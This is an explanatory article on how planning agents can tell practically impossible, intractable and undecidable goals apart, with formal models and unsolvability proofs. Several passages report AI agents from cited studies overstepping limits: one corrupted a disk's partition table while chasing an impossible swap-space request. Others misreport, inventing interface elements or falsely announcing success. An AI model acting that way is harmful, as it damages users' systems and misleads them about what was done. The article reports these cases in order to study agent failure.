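# How planning agents should recognise goals that are practically impossible

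## What makes a goal practically impossible

A goal is practically impossible if it contains no contradiction but an agent has almost no chance of reaching it, given the agent's evidence, means and time. One example is a person's goal of living for a million years. Most of the thinking about such goals comes from automated planning and philosophy. Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, studies how a machine can work out what to do, and how it can find out that nothing it could do would be enough. Philosophers have argued for decades over what people mean by "can" and "feasible". The question now matters in practice for AI because people give long tasks to AI agents (programs that operate tools, websites and computers on a user's behalf), and some of those tasks have no solution.

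### Agents, goals and plans

A planning agent is a system, such as a person, company or program, that chooses actions by working out which sequences of them would achieve a goal. The goal is the condition the agent is trying to make true, and a plan is a sequence of actions for doing so. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a textbook on AI planning, also treat planning as choosing and organising actions that can achieve a goal.

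The computer scientists Hobbs and Gordon add a condition in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*. An agent need not be able to achieve a goal directly, but a successful plan must break down into actions that somebody can take or events that will happen anyway. In their example, two people start a car by pushing it to the top of a hill and letting gravity pull it down. Plans for a million-year life fail this condition because every version contains a step like "stop ageing", which nobody yet knows how to break down into actions a person could take.

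Planning researchers write this down exactly. In the basic version that Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, sets out for students, there is a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, and a prediction function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent does action a in state s. A planning problem adds a starting state s₀ and a set of goal states S_g. A plan π solves the problem if its actions, taken in order from s₀, lead to a goal state:

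$$\gamma(s_0, \pi) \in S_g$$

In one of Nau's examples, a robot at loading dock 2 is holding a container that belongs at dock 1. The robot can achieve this goal by moving to dock 1 and putting the container down. Dock 2 connects only to dock 1, so if someone closes that route, no plan will work, however long the robot searches.

S, A and γ together make up the agent's model of the world, which the textbook chapter *Deliberation with Deterministic Models* (2016) calls "necessarily an imperfect approximation". Nau's examples of what can go wrong include a gripper that slips on a doorknob, a door that turns out to be locked, and a passer-by who saves the robot work by putting the missing object onto it. As the last example shows, a model can lack a plan that would work in the world, as well as contain one that would fail. An agent that finds no plan has therefore learned that its model contains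 none, which does not necessarily mean that the goal is impossible in the world.

### Ways for a goal to be out of reach

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten claims that something cannot be so or cannot be done, each true for a different reason. A planning agent can work with fewer distinctions. The useful ones separate goals by what would have to change to make them achievable.

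A self-contradictory goal can't be achieved unless it is reworded. No budget or discovery will let anyone be a married bachelor, because "bachelor" means "unmarried man". Some real requests contradict themselves less obviously. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents that operate a desktop computer. One task was to crop an image to −400 × −500 pixels, and some agents opened the image editor, loaded the picture and selected the crop tool before noticing that the dimensions made no sense. Another task was to protect confidential files by giving every user full access to them, which would defeat the purpose of the request.

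Other goals conflict with physical law, such as outrunning a beam of light. Philosophers disagree about whether the laws of nature could have been different, but this does not affect planning, because the agent cannot change them either way. The agent knows these laws from evidence, so it should be very confident in a well-tested law, but less confident than it is that no bachelor is married.

Other goals are practically impossible because the agent lacks the means or the time. The encyclopedia's example is getting from London to New York in under an hour, which no plane can do yet. Shayegani and colleagues asked their agents to create a 20,000 GB swap partition, which is disk space that the operating system uses as overflow for memory. The test machine had far less disk space than that, though a storage server might have enough.

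Finally, the chance may simply be negligible. No contradiction stands between a living person and one more year of life, and a million-year life is a million such years in a row. The trouble lies in the length of the run. (It lies in missing means too, since medicine has no treatment that would hold the risks down for so long; the kinds overlap, and a goal can be out of reach on several counts.)

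Under the definition at the start, a self-contradictory goal is impossible outright, while a goal is practically impossible if physical law rules it out, the means are missing or success is very unlikely. A prohibition doesn't make a goal impossible in either sense. One "cannot" deduct a holiday from one's taxes because the law forbids it, but one can still enter the deduction on the form. An agent that reports a forbidden goal as impossible misinforms its user, who might have been able to grant permission.

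### Impossible for whom, and by when

*The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis, 1976) gives the best-known account of why "can" shifts its meaning. On this account, something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and context determines which facts. An ape cannot speak Finnish because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis could speak Finnish relative to the facts about his own larynx and nervous system, but not relative to a larger set of facts that included his never having learned the language, so he could not have worked as a Finnish interpreter.

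Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that this does not work as stated if "compatible" means logically compatible. Speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it; the right sounds might come out by luck. The objection seems correct, and for a planning agent the repair is to put probability where Lewis had compatibility. Let Π be the plans the agent could carry out with its means before a deadline T, let E be its evidence, and let ε be some very small number fixed in advance. Then a goal g that is free of contradiction is practically impossible for that agent when

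$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; P(g \text{ by } T \mid \text{the agent follows } \pi,\; E) < \varepsilon$$

In words, even the best plan open to the agent has a negligible chance.

Whether a goal is practically impossible depends on the agent's knowledge, tools and time. An agent with time for only five guesses at a safe's ten-digit combination is very unlikely to open it. Some sequence of digits works, so a solution exists in the textbook planning sense, but the agent does not know which one, and its best plan has a one in two billion chance of success. The owner, who knows the combination, can easily open the same safe, and so can a locksmith with a drill. An agent with no deadline could also open it by trying every combination, provided the lock never jammed. If the first agent found the combination written down, the safe would be the same but opening it would become routine.

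The evidence E has to include only facts up to the present. Lewis was criticising fatalists, who count facts about the future as relevant and conclude that nobody can do anything except what they will do. In his example, he was not going to vote Republican that autumn, and it had been true since 1548 that he would not, yet he was able to. Lewis also noted that people often fail at things they are able to do, because success takes luck as well as ability. One failed attempt is therefore some evidence that a goal is practically impossible, but often weak evidence.

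Political philosophers reached a similar structure by asking which reforms are feasible. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes two tests from Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith. The first is a yes-or-no test, under which an outcome is feasible only if bringing it about breaks no hard constraint, meaning one that holds always and everywhere. The second is a matter of degree and compares how probable success is if the agent tries, given softer constraints that vary with circumstances. Because the second test assumes that the agent tries, a student's refusal to open the book does not show that the exam is impossible, and an agent's expectation that it will lose interest in a goal is no evidence about whether the goal is reachable. The formula above likewise assumes that the agent follows the plan.

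Hamlin's own contribution is to stress the difference between what is feasible absolutely, given the true laws of science and actual resources, and what is feasible relative to a state of knowledge. In 1905, space flight was feasible in the absolute sense but infeasible relative to what people knew. An engineer who judged it out of reach that year was being reasonable, even though later events overturned the judgement. Since no agent has access to the absolute facts, it can act only on the relative verdict, which holds only as of the date it was made. *Making sense of feasibility constraints* similarly argues that if talk of feasibility is to guide action, it should start from the acting agent's perspective and not from an observer's.

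Hamlin also points out that actions can be feasible separately but not together. An agent with 1,000 dollars may be able to buy a flight or replace a laptop, but not both. It should test each goal against the resources left after its other commitments. Otherwise, it may judge each goal possible when it can't achieve them all.

### Impossible and hopeless

Practical impossibility is a verdict about chances. Whether to go on trying is a separate matter, and the word for a negative answer here is "hopeless": a goal is hopeless when further effort is expected to return less than it costs. If q is the chance that further effort brings success, V the value of success, B the value of whatever else the effort produces along the way, and c its cost, the goal is hopeless when

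$$qV + B < c$$

A goal can be practically impossible even when success is likely. Suppose a company is owed a 20-dollar refund, and pursuing it has a 60 per cent chance of working but takes 30 dollars' worth of staff time. The expected return is 12 dollars, which is less than the cost, so the company should let the refund go even though it would probably get it.

The reverse case is just as common. A health service with no vaccine against a disease has practically no chance of eradicating it this year, but every clinic it opens still prevents infections, so B is large and the effort is worthwhile. Hamlin argues similarly that when an outcome is out of reach only given present knowledge, its desirability is a reason to fund research that might make it achievable. Attempts that need very few resources can also pass the test when q is tiny. So can attempts at extremely valuable goals, which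 is more troubling.

To keep the verdicts separate, whoever sets ε should ignore the goal's value, because V accounts for that afterwards. An agent that calls a goal "impossible" when it means "not worth the money" presents a value judgement as a fact, and its user, who may value the goal differently, has no way to object.

### Two mistakes and what they cost

An agent can continue a task that cannot succeed (a false continue) or stop one that would have succeeded (a false abort).

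Continuing with an infeasible task wastes effort, sometimes a lot. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the agent has the tools it needs. In their illustration, they remove the payment tool that a task requires. An agent that notices and stops uses less than a tenth as much effort as one that keeps reasoning and calling other tools until it fails. They define the false continue rate as the share of infeasible tasks on which the agent carries on.

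An agent that persists with a practically impossible goal can do damage as well as waste effort. When the agents that Shayegani and colleagues tested could not make the 20,000 GB partition through the graphical interface, some turned to low-level disk commands, and in some runs they corrupted the partition table so that the machine would no longer start. The user had only asked for more swap space, and would have lost the computer if it had not been virtual. Persistence can also lead to a false report. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a collection of tests for invented facts and actions in AI agents, describes agents that face an unachievable goal and make up buttons that are not on the screen, fill in the wrong fields, skip the step they cannot do, or announce success early. A false report of success may be worse than an honest failure, because the user stops looking for another way to reach the goal.

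False aborts are harder to notice than false continues because nobody sees the result that an abandoned attempt would have produced. An agent that gives up too readily can therefore look prudent. It can also score well, because a program that refused every task would have a false continue rate of zero. Any measure of false continues needs a companion measure taken on tasks that the agent can complete.

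How to trade one mistake against the other depends on their sizes. Let p be the chance that the attempt would succeed, W the cost of a wasted attempt, and L the net loss from giving up on an attempt that would have worked. Carrying on is the better bet when pL > (1 − p)W, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{W}{W + L}$$

If losing the goal would be nine times as bad as wasting an attempt, the agent should try whenever its chance of success is above one in ten. If the attempt might wreck the machine, failure would be much worse, and the required chance of success rises steeply. This is a reason to treat reversible and irreversible steps differently within a single task. An agent can look for free disk space even when it is unlikely to find any, but it should require far better odds before it rewrites the partition table.

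### The order of work

An agent that doubts a goal should start with the checks that take the least effort. The negative crop size, for example, was visible before anyone opened the image editor.

1. Sort the goal. Read it for contradictions, for conflicts with physical law and for mere prohibitions, then write down the means, the deadline and the evidence. Undecidability, which belongs to whole classes of questions, is seldom the trouble with a single goal.
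2. Look for a proof. If the agent has a formal model of the task, it may be able to show that no plan in the model reaches the goal.
3. Failing a proof, weigh the evidence and estimate the chance of the best plan available.
4. Set a limit on effort before starting, from the cost of trying and the value of success.
5. Keep the commitment or drop it, by a condition fixed beforehand, and note what new fact would reopen the question.
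6. Replace a dropped goal with one that serves the same purpose. The user who asked for 20,000 GB of swap space probably wanted programs to stop running out of memory, and a partition that fits on the disk may do.

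## Telling a hopeless goal from an undecidable problem

A goal is hopeless if it is not worth further effort. Undecidability is a property of an infinite class of yes-or-no questions, and it means that no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. Many questions in an undecidable class are easy, so an agent that has searched for a long time without finding a plan should not treat undecidability as a reason to give up.

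### The halting problem

The standard example of an undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program p eventually stops when it runs on a given input x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly for every p and x. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, sketches a short proof that relies on the fact that one program can take another program's text as its input.

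1. Suppose someone has written a program D that takes any p and x, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use D to build another program, H. Given the text of a program x, H runs D to find out whether x halts when its input is its own text. If D outputs "halts", H goes into an endless loop. If D outputs "runs forever", H stops.
3. Now run H on its own text. If D outputs "halts" for this case, H loops, so D was wrong. If D outputs "runs forever", H stops, so D was wrong again.
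4. D therefore fails on at least one case, which contradicts the supposition. No such program exists.

H depends on D, so a different decider would have a different troublesome program, which D might handle correctly. The proof therefore shows that every proposed decider fails on some program, but not that they all fail on the same one.

### A class of questions and a single case

For any one program and input, some algorithm gives the right answer. It is either "print yes" or "print no", even if nobody knows which. Poonen notes that a single question therefore cannot be undecidable in this sense. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a paper on quantum physics, extends the point to any finite list. For ν questions there are 2^ν possible sets of answers, and an algorithm that outputs the correct set is always right, so only an infinite class of questions can be undecidable.

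People have settled many individual cases of the halting problem. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a small table of rules, whose size depends on how many internal states the machine has. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) enumerated 181,385,789 five-state machines and determined whether each one halts when started on a blank tape. The slowest to halt takes 47,176,870 steps, so any five-state machine that runs longer from a blank tape will never halt. No algorithm can compute the corresponding number for every size of machine, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

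Mathematicians also use "undecidable" to mean "independent", which is the clearer word. A statement is independent of a set of axioms if the axioms prove neither it nor its negation. The continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, provided ZFC is consistent. Independence does apply to single statements, but only relative to particular axioms, and stronger axioms may prove or disprove the statement.

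Poonen explains how the two senses connect. For an undecidable class of questions, any set of axioms that a computer can list leaves infinitely many questions open. If the axioms settled every question, a program could decide the class by listing proofs until it reached the right one. If they left only finitely many open, the program could look up those answers in a table.

A plan proves that its task is solvable, because anyone can step through its actions in the model and check that they end in a goal state. So if reasonable axioms cannot settle whether a task has a plan, it has none. Undecidability can prevent an agent from learning that no plan exists, but a search with unlimited time will still find any plan that does exist.

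### Searches that end only with a yes

The simplest exhaustive search checks every plan with one action, then every plan with two, and so on. If the shortest plan has twelve actions, the search will find it. If there is no plan, the search may go on forever, and the agent never learns whether a longer plan would have worked. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) describes algorithms of this kind, which stop when a solution exists but may not stop otherwise. A problem that has such an algorithm is called semidecidable. The halting problem is also semidecidable, as *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) notes, because running a program that halts will eventually show that it halts.

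A search can prove that no plan exists if the model has finitely many states. The agent keeps a list of the states it has reached, and once no action from any of them leads to a new one, it has seen everything reachable. If no state on the list satisfies the goal, no plan exists. Plan existence is therefore decidable in the basic textbook model, which has finitely many states.

The list may never close if something in the model can grow without limit. Suppose a robot can add boxes to a pile or remove them, but only in pairs. The pile starts empty, has no maximum height, and should end up with seven boxes. The search will try piles of two, four, six and eight boxes, and continue forever. A person sees at once that seven is odd and the goal is unreachable. So even when a search would never end, a short argument may settle the case. (The next section covers such proofs.)

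Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, worked out when plan existence is decidable for a common family of planning languages. It is decidable if the language has finitely many names for things, but generally only semidecidable if the language has function symbols, such as "next", which can build endless new names like next(0) and next(next(0)). Numbers without a limit also make planning undecidable, according to *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025), although some numbers have a limit even when none is stated. For example, if an agent can light each match only once, the count of lit matches cannot exceed the number of matches.

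The goal of living for a million years raises none of these difficulties, because it concerns one person and a fixed date. No theorem proves that the person will die before then, but an agent can be almost certain of it from evidence about how people die. A theorem that a class of problems is undecidable gives no probability for any particular case. An agent therefore can't use undecidability as evidence that its goal is unachievable, and it doesn't need a theorem to judge a goal practically impossible.

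Rucker (2004), in *Natural Unsolvability*, treats lives, economies and scientific projects as computations, and conjectures that most complex natural computations have unsolvable halting problems. His examples include the question "Which research programs are utterly hopeless?" He writes that in such cases "all you can do is watch and wait, maybe forever."

That conclusion does not follow even if the conjecture is true. Unsolvability rules out a method that is right about every research programme, but not one that is right about 99 in 100, or certainty about a particular programme, such as an attempt to build a perpetual motion machine. Some of Rucker's questions are also answered in finite time, since a person's death settles whether they will ever get rich. The argument supports only a more modest warning that no checklist is likely to catch every doomed project.

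### Decidable but too expensive

A problem can be decidable and still require far too much computation to solve. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a very simple kind of planning in which a state consists of n conditions, each true or false, and an action requires some conditions to hold and changes others. There are at most 2ⁿ states, so an exhaustive search always ends.

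Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the task. This holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The proof turns each step of a memory-limited Turing machine into a planning action, so a planner that could solve every such task could also answer any yes-or-no question that such a machine can.

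An algorithm can search for a plan using little memory, but the search can take far too long to finish. To test for a plan of at most N actions from state S₁ to state S₂, it can try every possible midpoint S₃, test whether N/2 actions are enough for each half, and split the halves again in the same way. Since each split halves N, the algorithm has to store only about log₂ N states at once. But a task with 100 conditions can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them.

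These are worst cases, and a particular task may be much easier. Bylander found that planning is fast if no action requires a condition to be false and each action changes only one condition. A slightly modified version of stacking blocks fits this description, and an agent can solve it by taking every stack apart and then building the required ones from the table up. An agent whose task belongs to an intractable class should therefore look for such structure in the task before giving up.

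Sometimes it is easy to find out whether a plan exists, but carrying it out would take too long. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. As Erol and colleagues point out, the length of the shortest plan is easy to compute, but writing out the plan takes exponential time. With 64 discs, the shortest plan has 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, which would take about 585 billion years at one move per second. The goal is therefore practically impossible for a human player, even though a plan exists.

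### Where plan existence is undecidable

The previous section defined a goal as practically impossible if no plan has at least some small chance ε of achieving it before a deadline T. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a chosen threshold. This is almost the same question without the deadline, so without T an agent would have no general method for applying the definition.

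*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that even if the world has finitely many states, there are infinitely many ways to spread probability over them. For example, a robot trying to move from one room to another may have a 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt and be unable to see which room it is in. After one attempt it is 50 per cent sure that it has arrived, after two 75 per cent, and after three 87.5 per cent. Each attempt leaves it with a new degree of confidence, so a search through its possible states of belief may never run out of new ones.

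In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) extended the result to a broad class of problems in which an agent has no fixed end date and only probabilistic information about the world. Even finding an approximate answer to these problems is undecidable if rewards count equally whenever they arrive. Discounting later rewards makes approximation possible. For example, if each step's reward is at most 1 and counts for 99 per cent as much as the previous step's, all the rewards after step 1,500 add less than 0.0001 in total, so an agent can ignore them.

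Planning can also be undecidable when it concerns what agents know. In epistemic planning, a goal might be for Ann to learn a password without Bob finding out that she knows it. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) reports that whether a plan exists is undecidable in general with two agents, but decidable if actions' preconditions mention only plain facts, not knowledge. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settles a case in between by proving it undecidable. In that case, preconditions may mention what an agent knows about plain facts, but not what it knows about knowledge, and actions change only what agents know.

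The proof is a reduction: it turns every case of a problem already known to be undecidable into a planning task. Achilleos starts from Post's correspondence problem. Each block in a given set has one string of symbols on top and another on the bottom, and the question is whether some row of blocks, with repeats allowed, reads the same along the top as along the bottom. Take these two blocks:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 10 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 01 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

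Side by side, the blocks read 101 along both the top and the bottom, so this set has a match. No algorithm can determine for every set whether it has a match, because for any program one can construct a set of blocks that has a match exactly when the program halts.

The planning task represents the agent's knowledge as a graph of the situations it considers possible. Two branches of the graph spell out the top and bottom strings. A plan has two stages.

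1. For each block there is an action that adds the block's top string to one branch and its bottom string to the other. The agent can use these actions as often as it likes.
2. Another action ends the building stage. After that, the agent can only remove the last symbol from both branches, and this works only if the two symbols match. The goal is to empty both branches, having used at least one block.

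For the two blocks above, one plan is to add the first block, add the second, end the building stage, and then remove 1, 0 and 1. In general, a plan exists exactly when the blocks have a match. An algorithm that decided whether a plan exists would therefore also decide Post's problem, and through it the halting problem, which no algorithm can decide.

Achilleos also describes restrictions that make the problem decidable. One is to consider only a single agent that always knows what it does not know. Its actions can only rule out possibilities, so it never needs more actions than there were possibilities at the start. Another is to limit the length of the plan.

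### What a deadline buys

Limiting plan length suggests a general argument that real agents never meet undecidability. An agent with b available actions and time for at most k of them has only this many plans to consider:

$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^k$$

An agent with a time limit has only a finite number of plans it could carry out, so it can in principle check them all. Every real agent has such a limit, so undecidability is a problem only for imaginary agents with unlimited time.

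*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that plan existence with a length limit is decidable even in languages with function symbols. A deadline also helps with probabilistic planning because it limits plan length. But a finite search can still be too large to finish. With ten actions available at each step, there are more than 10³⁰ plans of up to thirty steps.

Limiting a plan's length does not always make the search easier. Erol and colleagues compared how hard it is to decide whether any plan exists with how hard it is to decide whether one exists within k steps. In some planning languages the limit helps, because it excludes extraordinarily long plans. In the simple kind of planning that Bylander studied, both questions are PSPACE-complete. The limit makes the question harder when actions never undo anything and never require a condition to be false. Deciding whether any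 plan exists is then fast, but deciding whether a short one exists is NP-complete, which means that all known methods can take exponential time. The second question is harder because, to save steps, the agent has to find actions that serve several subgoals at once.

A deadline also narrows the answer, because showing that no plan works within k steps doesn't rule out a longer plan. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* describes a six-state Turing machine that halts, but only after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, where 10↑↑n is a tower of n tens, each one the exponent of the ten below it. The machine would still be running at any realistic deadline, and an observer who then reported that it never halts would be wrong. An agent should state the deadline along with its verdict, since the user may be able to extend the deadline.

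The more serious weakness is that a deadline may limit how long the agent can work without limiting the period the goal covers. Suppose a user wants, by Friday, a program that will never crash on any input. The agent can write only finitely many programs by Friday, but each could run indefinitely, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever crash. A list of correct answers for those programs exists, as it does for any finite set of programs, but this does not help the agent find it. The agent could instead promise that the program will not crash during its first hour on any input up to a certain size, which is checkable in principle but weaker than what the user requested.

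So the argument works for goals that have their own end date, such as living for a million years. For these, the obstacle is the resources required or poor odds. An agent with an open-ended goal may still face an undecidable class of problems, and has to rely on what it can establish about the particular case.

### An impossible tool and an open question

Suppose a user asks an agent for a tool that can tell whether any given program halts. Turing proved that nobody can build one. The agent can drop the goal as confidently as if the user had asked for a married bachelor, although here it took a proof to find the contradiction.

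If the user asks whether one particular program halts, Turing's theorem gives the agent no reason to refuse. The agent can run the program, look for a repeating pattern or try to prove that a loop must end. It may succeed, as Blanchard and colleagues did for every five-state machine, or it may get stuck. BusyBeaverWiki lists a six-state machine called Antihydra whose behaviour depends on an unsolved problem about the results of applying a simple arithmetic rule repeatedly. The answer is unknown, but nobody has shown that it is impossible to find.

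An agent can sometimes be confident about such a case without a proof. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed to a 230-state Turing machine that halts only if ZFC contains a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove this, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence that the machine never halts.

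Open questions can also be answered quickly. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof on 20 November 2026, in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Other mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checkers accepted it. An agent that had taken the long wait as evidence that nobody could settle the question would have been wrong.

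### Which diagnosis, and what to do

A goal can belong to an undecidable class and also be practically hopeless. If the evidence shows that its chance of success is negligible, the agent should act on that evidence.

| Diagnosis | What the agent has learned | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | The goal conflicts with itself or with a theorem | A tool that decides halting for every program | Stop, explain the conflict and ask what the user needs |
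| Practically impossible | Even the best available plan has a negligible chance | Living for a million years | Report the verdict with its deadline and evidence; continue only if the effort is worthwhile anyway |
| Intractable | A method exists but may cost too much | Searching all the states of a task with 100 conditions | Look for structure that makes this case easier, or accept a less ambitious result |
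| Undecidable in general | No method is right about every case in the class | Planning with numbers that can grow without limit | Study this case; divide a limited amount of time between looking for a plan and looking for a proof that none exists |
| Merely unknown | Nobody has found the answer yet | Whether Antihydra halts | Say so, estimate the chances and note what would settle the question |

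## Proving from a model that no plan exists

A planning agent with a formal model of its task can sometimes prove that the model contains no plan. The proof is a set of states that contains the starting state but no goal state, and that no available action leads out of. An exhaustive search produces such a set when it finishes, but many searches are too large to finish. Planning researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove that no plan exists without visiting every state.

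### Describing a task in STRIPS

Most planners read tasks in some version of STRIPS, a notation that dates from 1971. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, write a STRIPS task as

$$\Pi = \langle V, A, I, G \rangle$$

V is a finite set of facts, each true or false, and A is a finite set of actions. I contains the facts that are true at the start, and G the facts that must be true at the end. A state is the set of facts that hold in it, so it is a goal state if it contains everything in G. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), facts it makes true, add(a), and facts it makes false, del(a). The agent can take the action in state s if s contains all the preconditions, and the next state is

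$$s[a] = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

Suppose a robot stands in room 0 of a corridor whose rooms are numbered 0 to 4. It has three units of fuel, burns one each time it moves to a neighbouring room, and has to reach room 4. The facts are at-0 to at-4 and fuel-0 to fuel-3, with I = {at-0, fuel-3} and G = {at-4}. The action of moving from room 0 to room 1 on a full tank looks like this:

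- pre = {at-0, fuel-3}
- add = {at-1, fuel-2}
- del = {at-0, fuel-3}

There is one such action for each direction between neighbouring rooms and each fuel level above zero, which makes 24. The goal is four moves away, so the robot obviously can't reach it. The example is useful because some of the methods below fail to detect this.

### A set of states with no way out

Eriksson and colleagues call their proof an inductive certificate. It is a set of states S that meets three conditions:

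1. S contains the starting state I.
2. S contains no goal state.
3. If s is in S and the agent can take action a in s, then s[a] is also in S.

*Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* (2018), a shorter account, illustrates the third condition with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them. Once a box touches an outer wall, the player can slide it along the wall but never get it off, so no move leads out of the set of states with the box on that wall. If the marked square is somewhere else, the puzzle can no longer be solved.

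A certificate exists exactly when the task has no plan. Suppose first that S is a certificate. Any sequence of actions starts in S by condition 1 and never leaves it by condition 3, so it ends in S, which contains no goal state by condition 2. Therefore no sequence is a plan. Now suppose that the task has no plan, and let S be the set of all states reachable from I. S contains I. It contains no goal state, because a sequence of actions reaching one would be a plan. No action leads out of S, because any state an action leads to from a reachable state is also reachable. So S is a certificate.

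Each of the robot's states is a pair (room, fuel). The robot can reach only (0,3), (1,2), (2,1), (3,0), (0,1) and (1,0). None of these is in room 4, so the six states are a certificate.

A longer corridor would need a longer list, but there is a description that does not grow. Let S be all the states in which the robot is in exactly one room, its tank has exactly one level, and

$$\text{room} + \text{fuel} \le 3$$

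The start state is in S, the set of states where the room number plus the fuel is at most 3, because 0 + 3 = 3. No goal state is in S, because the sum in room 4 is at least 4. No action leads out of S, because moving right adds one to the room number and uses one unit of fuel, which leaves the sum unchanged, and moving left lowers the sum by two. S has ten states, four of which the robot can never reach, such as (2,0). A certificate may contain such extra states as long as it has no goal state and no action leads out of it. For a robot with 999 units of fuel and a goal 1,000 rooms away, the same inequality works with 999 in place of 3.

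A planner writes S as a logical formula and hands it to a separate program, the verifier. The first two conditions are easy to test. For the third, the verifier checks whether each action could lead from a state that satisfies the formula to one that violates it. Eriksson and colleagues proved that for several common types of formula, the whole check takes polynomial time in the size of the formula and the task. The user then has to trust only the verifier, which can be much simpler than the planner.

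### Ignoring what actions undo

The fastest way to look for a proof is to make the task easier and show that even the easier version has no plan. One popular simplification, called delete relaxation, ignores every del(a), so facts stay true once an action has made them true. The planner starts with the facts in I, applies every action whose preconditions are among its facts, adds the new facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Each round before the last adds at least one fact, so there can be at most one more round than there are facts. If some goal fact never appears, the original task has no plan.

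This method is sound, meaning it never reports a solvable task as unsolvable. STRIPS preconditions only require facts to be true, so extra facts never block an action, and any real plan still works when actions never make facts false. The method detects goals that need something no available action can supply, such as a purchase when the payment tool is missing. It also yields a certificate, which is the set of all states where every fact that never appeared is false.

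Delete relaxation misses nearly every impossibility that comes from using up a resource. In the simplified problem, after one move the robot is in rooms 0 and 1 at once, and its tank is at both level three and level two. The robot never runs out of fuel, so it reaches room 4.

A stronger method, called h², also tracks which pairs of facts can be true together. It finds that at-1 and fuel-3 can never be true together, and by following the pairs along the corridor it proves that the robot cannot reach its goal. Tracking triples or larger groups proves more tasks unsolvable but takes more computation. *Adapting h++ for Proving Plan Non-Existence* (Haslum, 2016) describes a planner that keeps strengthening the relaxation as long as the simplified task still has a plan. If the original task is unsolvable, this is certain to prove it eventually, although the strengthened task may grow exponentially.

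### Looking at a few variables

A planner can also simplify the task into a projection, which keeps only a few variables and removes the others from the start, the goal and the actions. (A variable may have several values, so the robot's position is one variable with five values.) Any plan for the full task also works for the projection, because the projection's actions have fewer preconditions. So if the projection has no plan, neither does the full task.

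In *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency*, Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg (2013) check every projection onto one variable, then every projection onto two, and so on up to a chosen size k. In one of their test tasks, a truck that holds one package must take two packages along a one-way road, while a second truck must move eight packages between eight connected places. The second job is easy, but it creates so many states that every standard planner they tried ran out of time or memory. Their method took 106 milliseconds, because four variables are enough to show that the task is unsolvable: the first truck's position, whether it is full, and the positions of its two packages.

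Bäckström and colleagues' method detected all six of their unsolvable test tasks. A related method that selects its projections more opportunistically detected three, and the family of methods that includes h² detected four. The ordinary planners detected only one. Guidance towards a goal doesn't help when the goal is unreachable, and on that task a plain search with no guidance took 10 seconds, while the guided planners that succeeded took more than 16 minutes. Six tasks are a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge, and they designed some of the tasks for this test.

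The number of projections grows quickly with k. A task with 50 variables has 1,225 pairs to check but almost 100 million sets of seven. Some impossible tasks also look solvable in every small projection. Bäckström and colleagues describe what amounts to a ring of switches, all off, where the agent can turn on each switch only if the one before it is on, so it can never turn on any of them. But if a projection leaves out any switch, the next one loses its precondition and the agent can turn on the rest from there, so only the full task reveals the problem. Delete relaxation detects it immediately because no action is available at the start. However, delete relaxation misses the robot's fuel shortage, which a projection onto position and fuel reveals, so planners do well to try both methods.

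Leaving out the wrong variable can make an impossible task look solvable. If a projection records whether the truck is full but not where a certain package is, "unloading" that package marks the truck as empty even if the package isn't in it, so the truck's capacity is effectively unlimited. In *Django*, Gnad, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2016) give the example of a truck with too little fuel to deliver its packages. A projection that leaves out the packages has no goal left, so doing nothing solves it. Their planner keeps the packages and ignores deletes only for them, so the truck has to make the deliveries and still runs out of fuel.

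Planners often store the results of a projection in a table called a pattern database. While searching the full task, the planner looks up each new state in the table and discards the state if its projected version cannot reach the goal.

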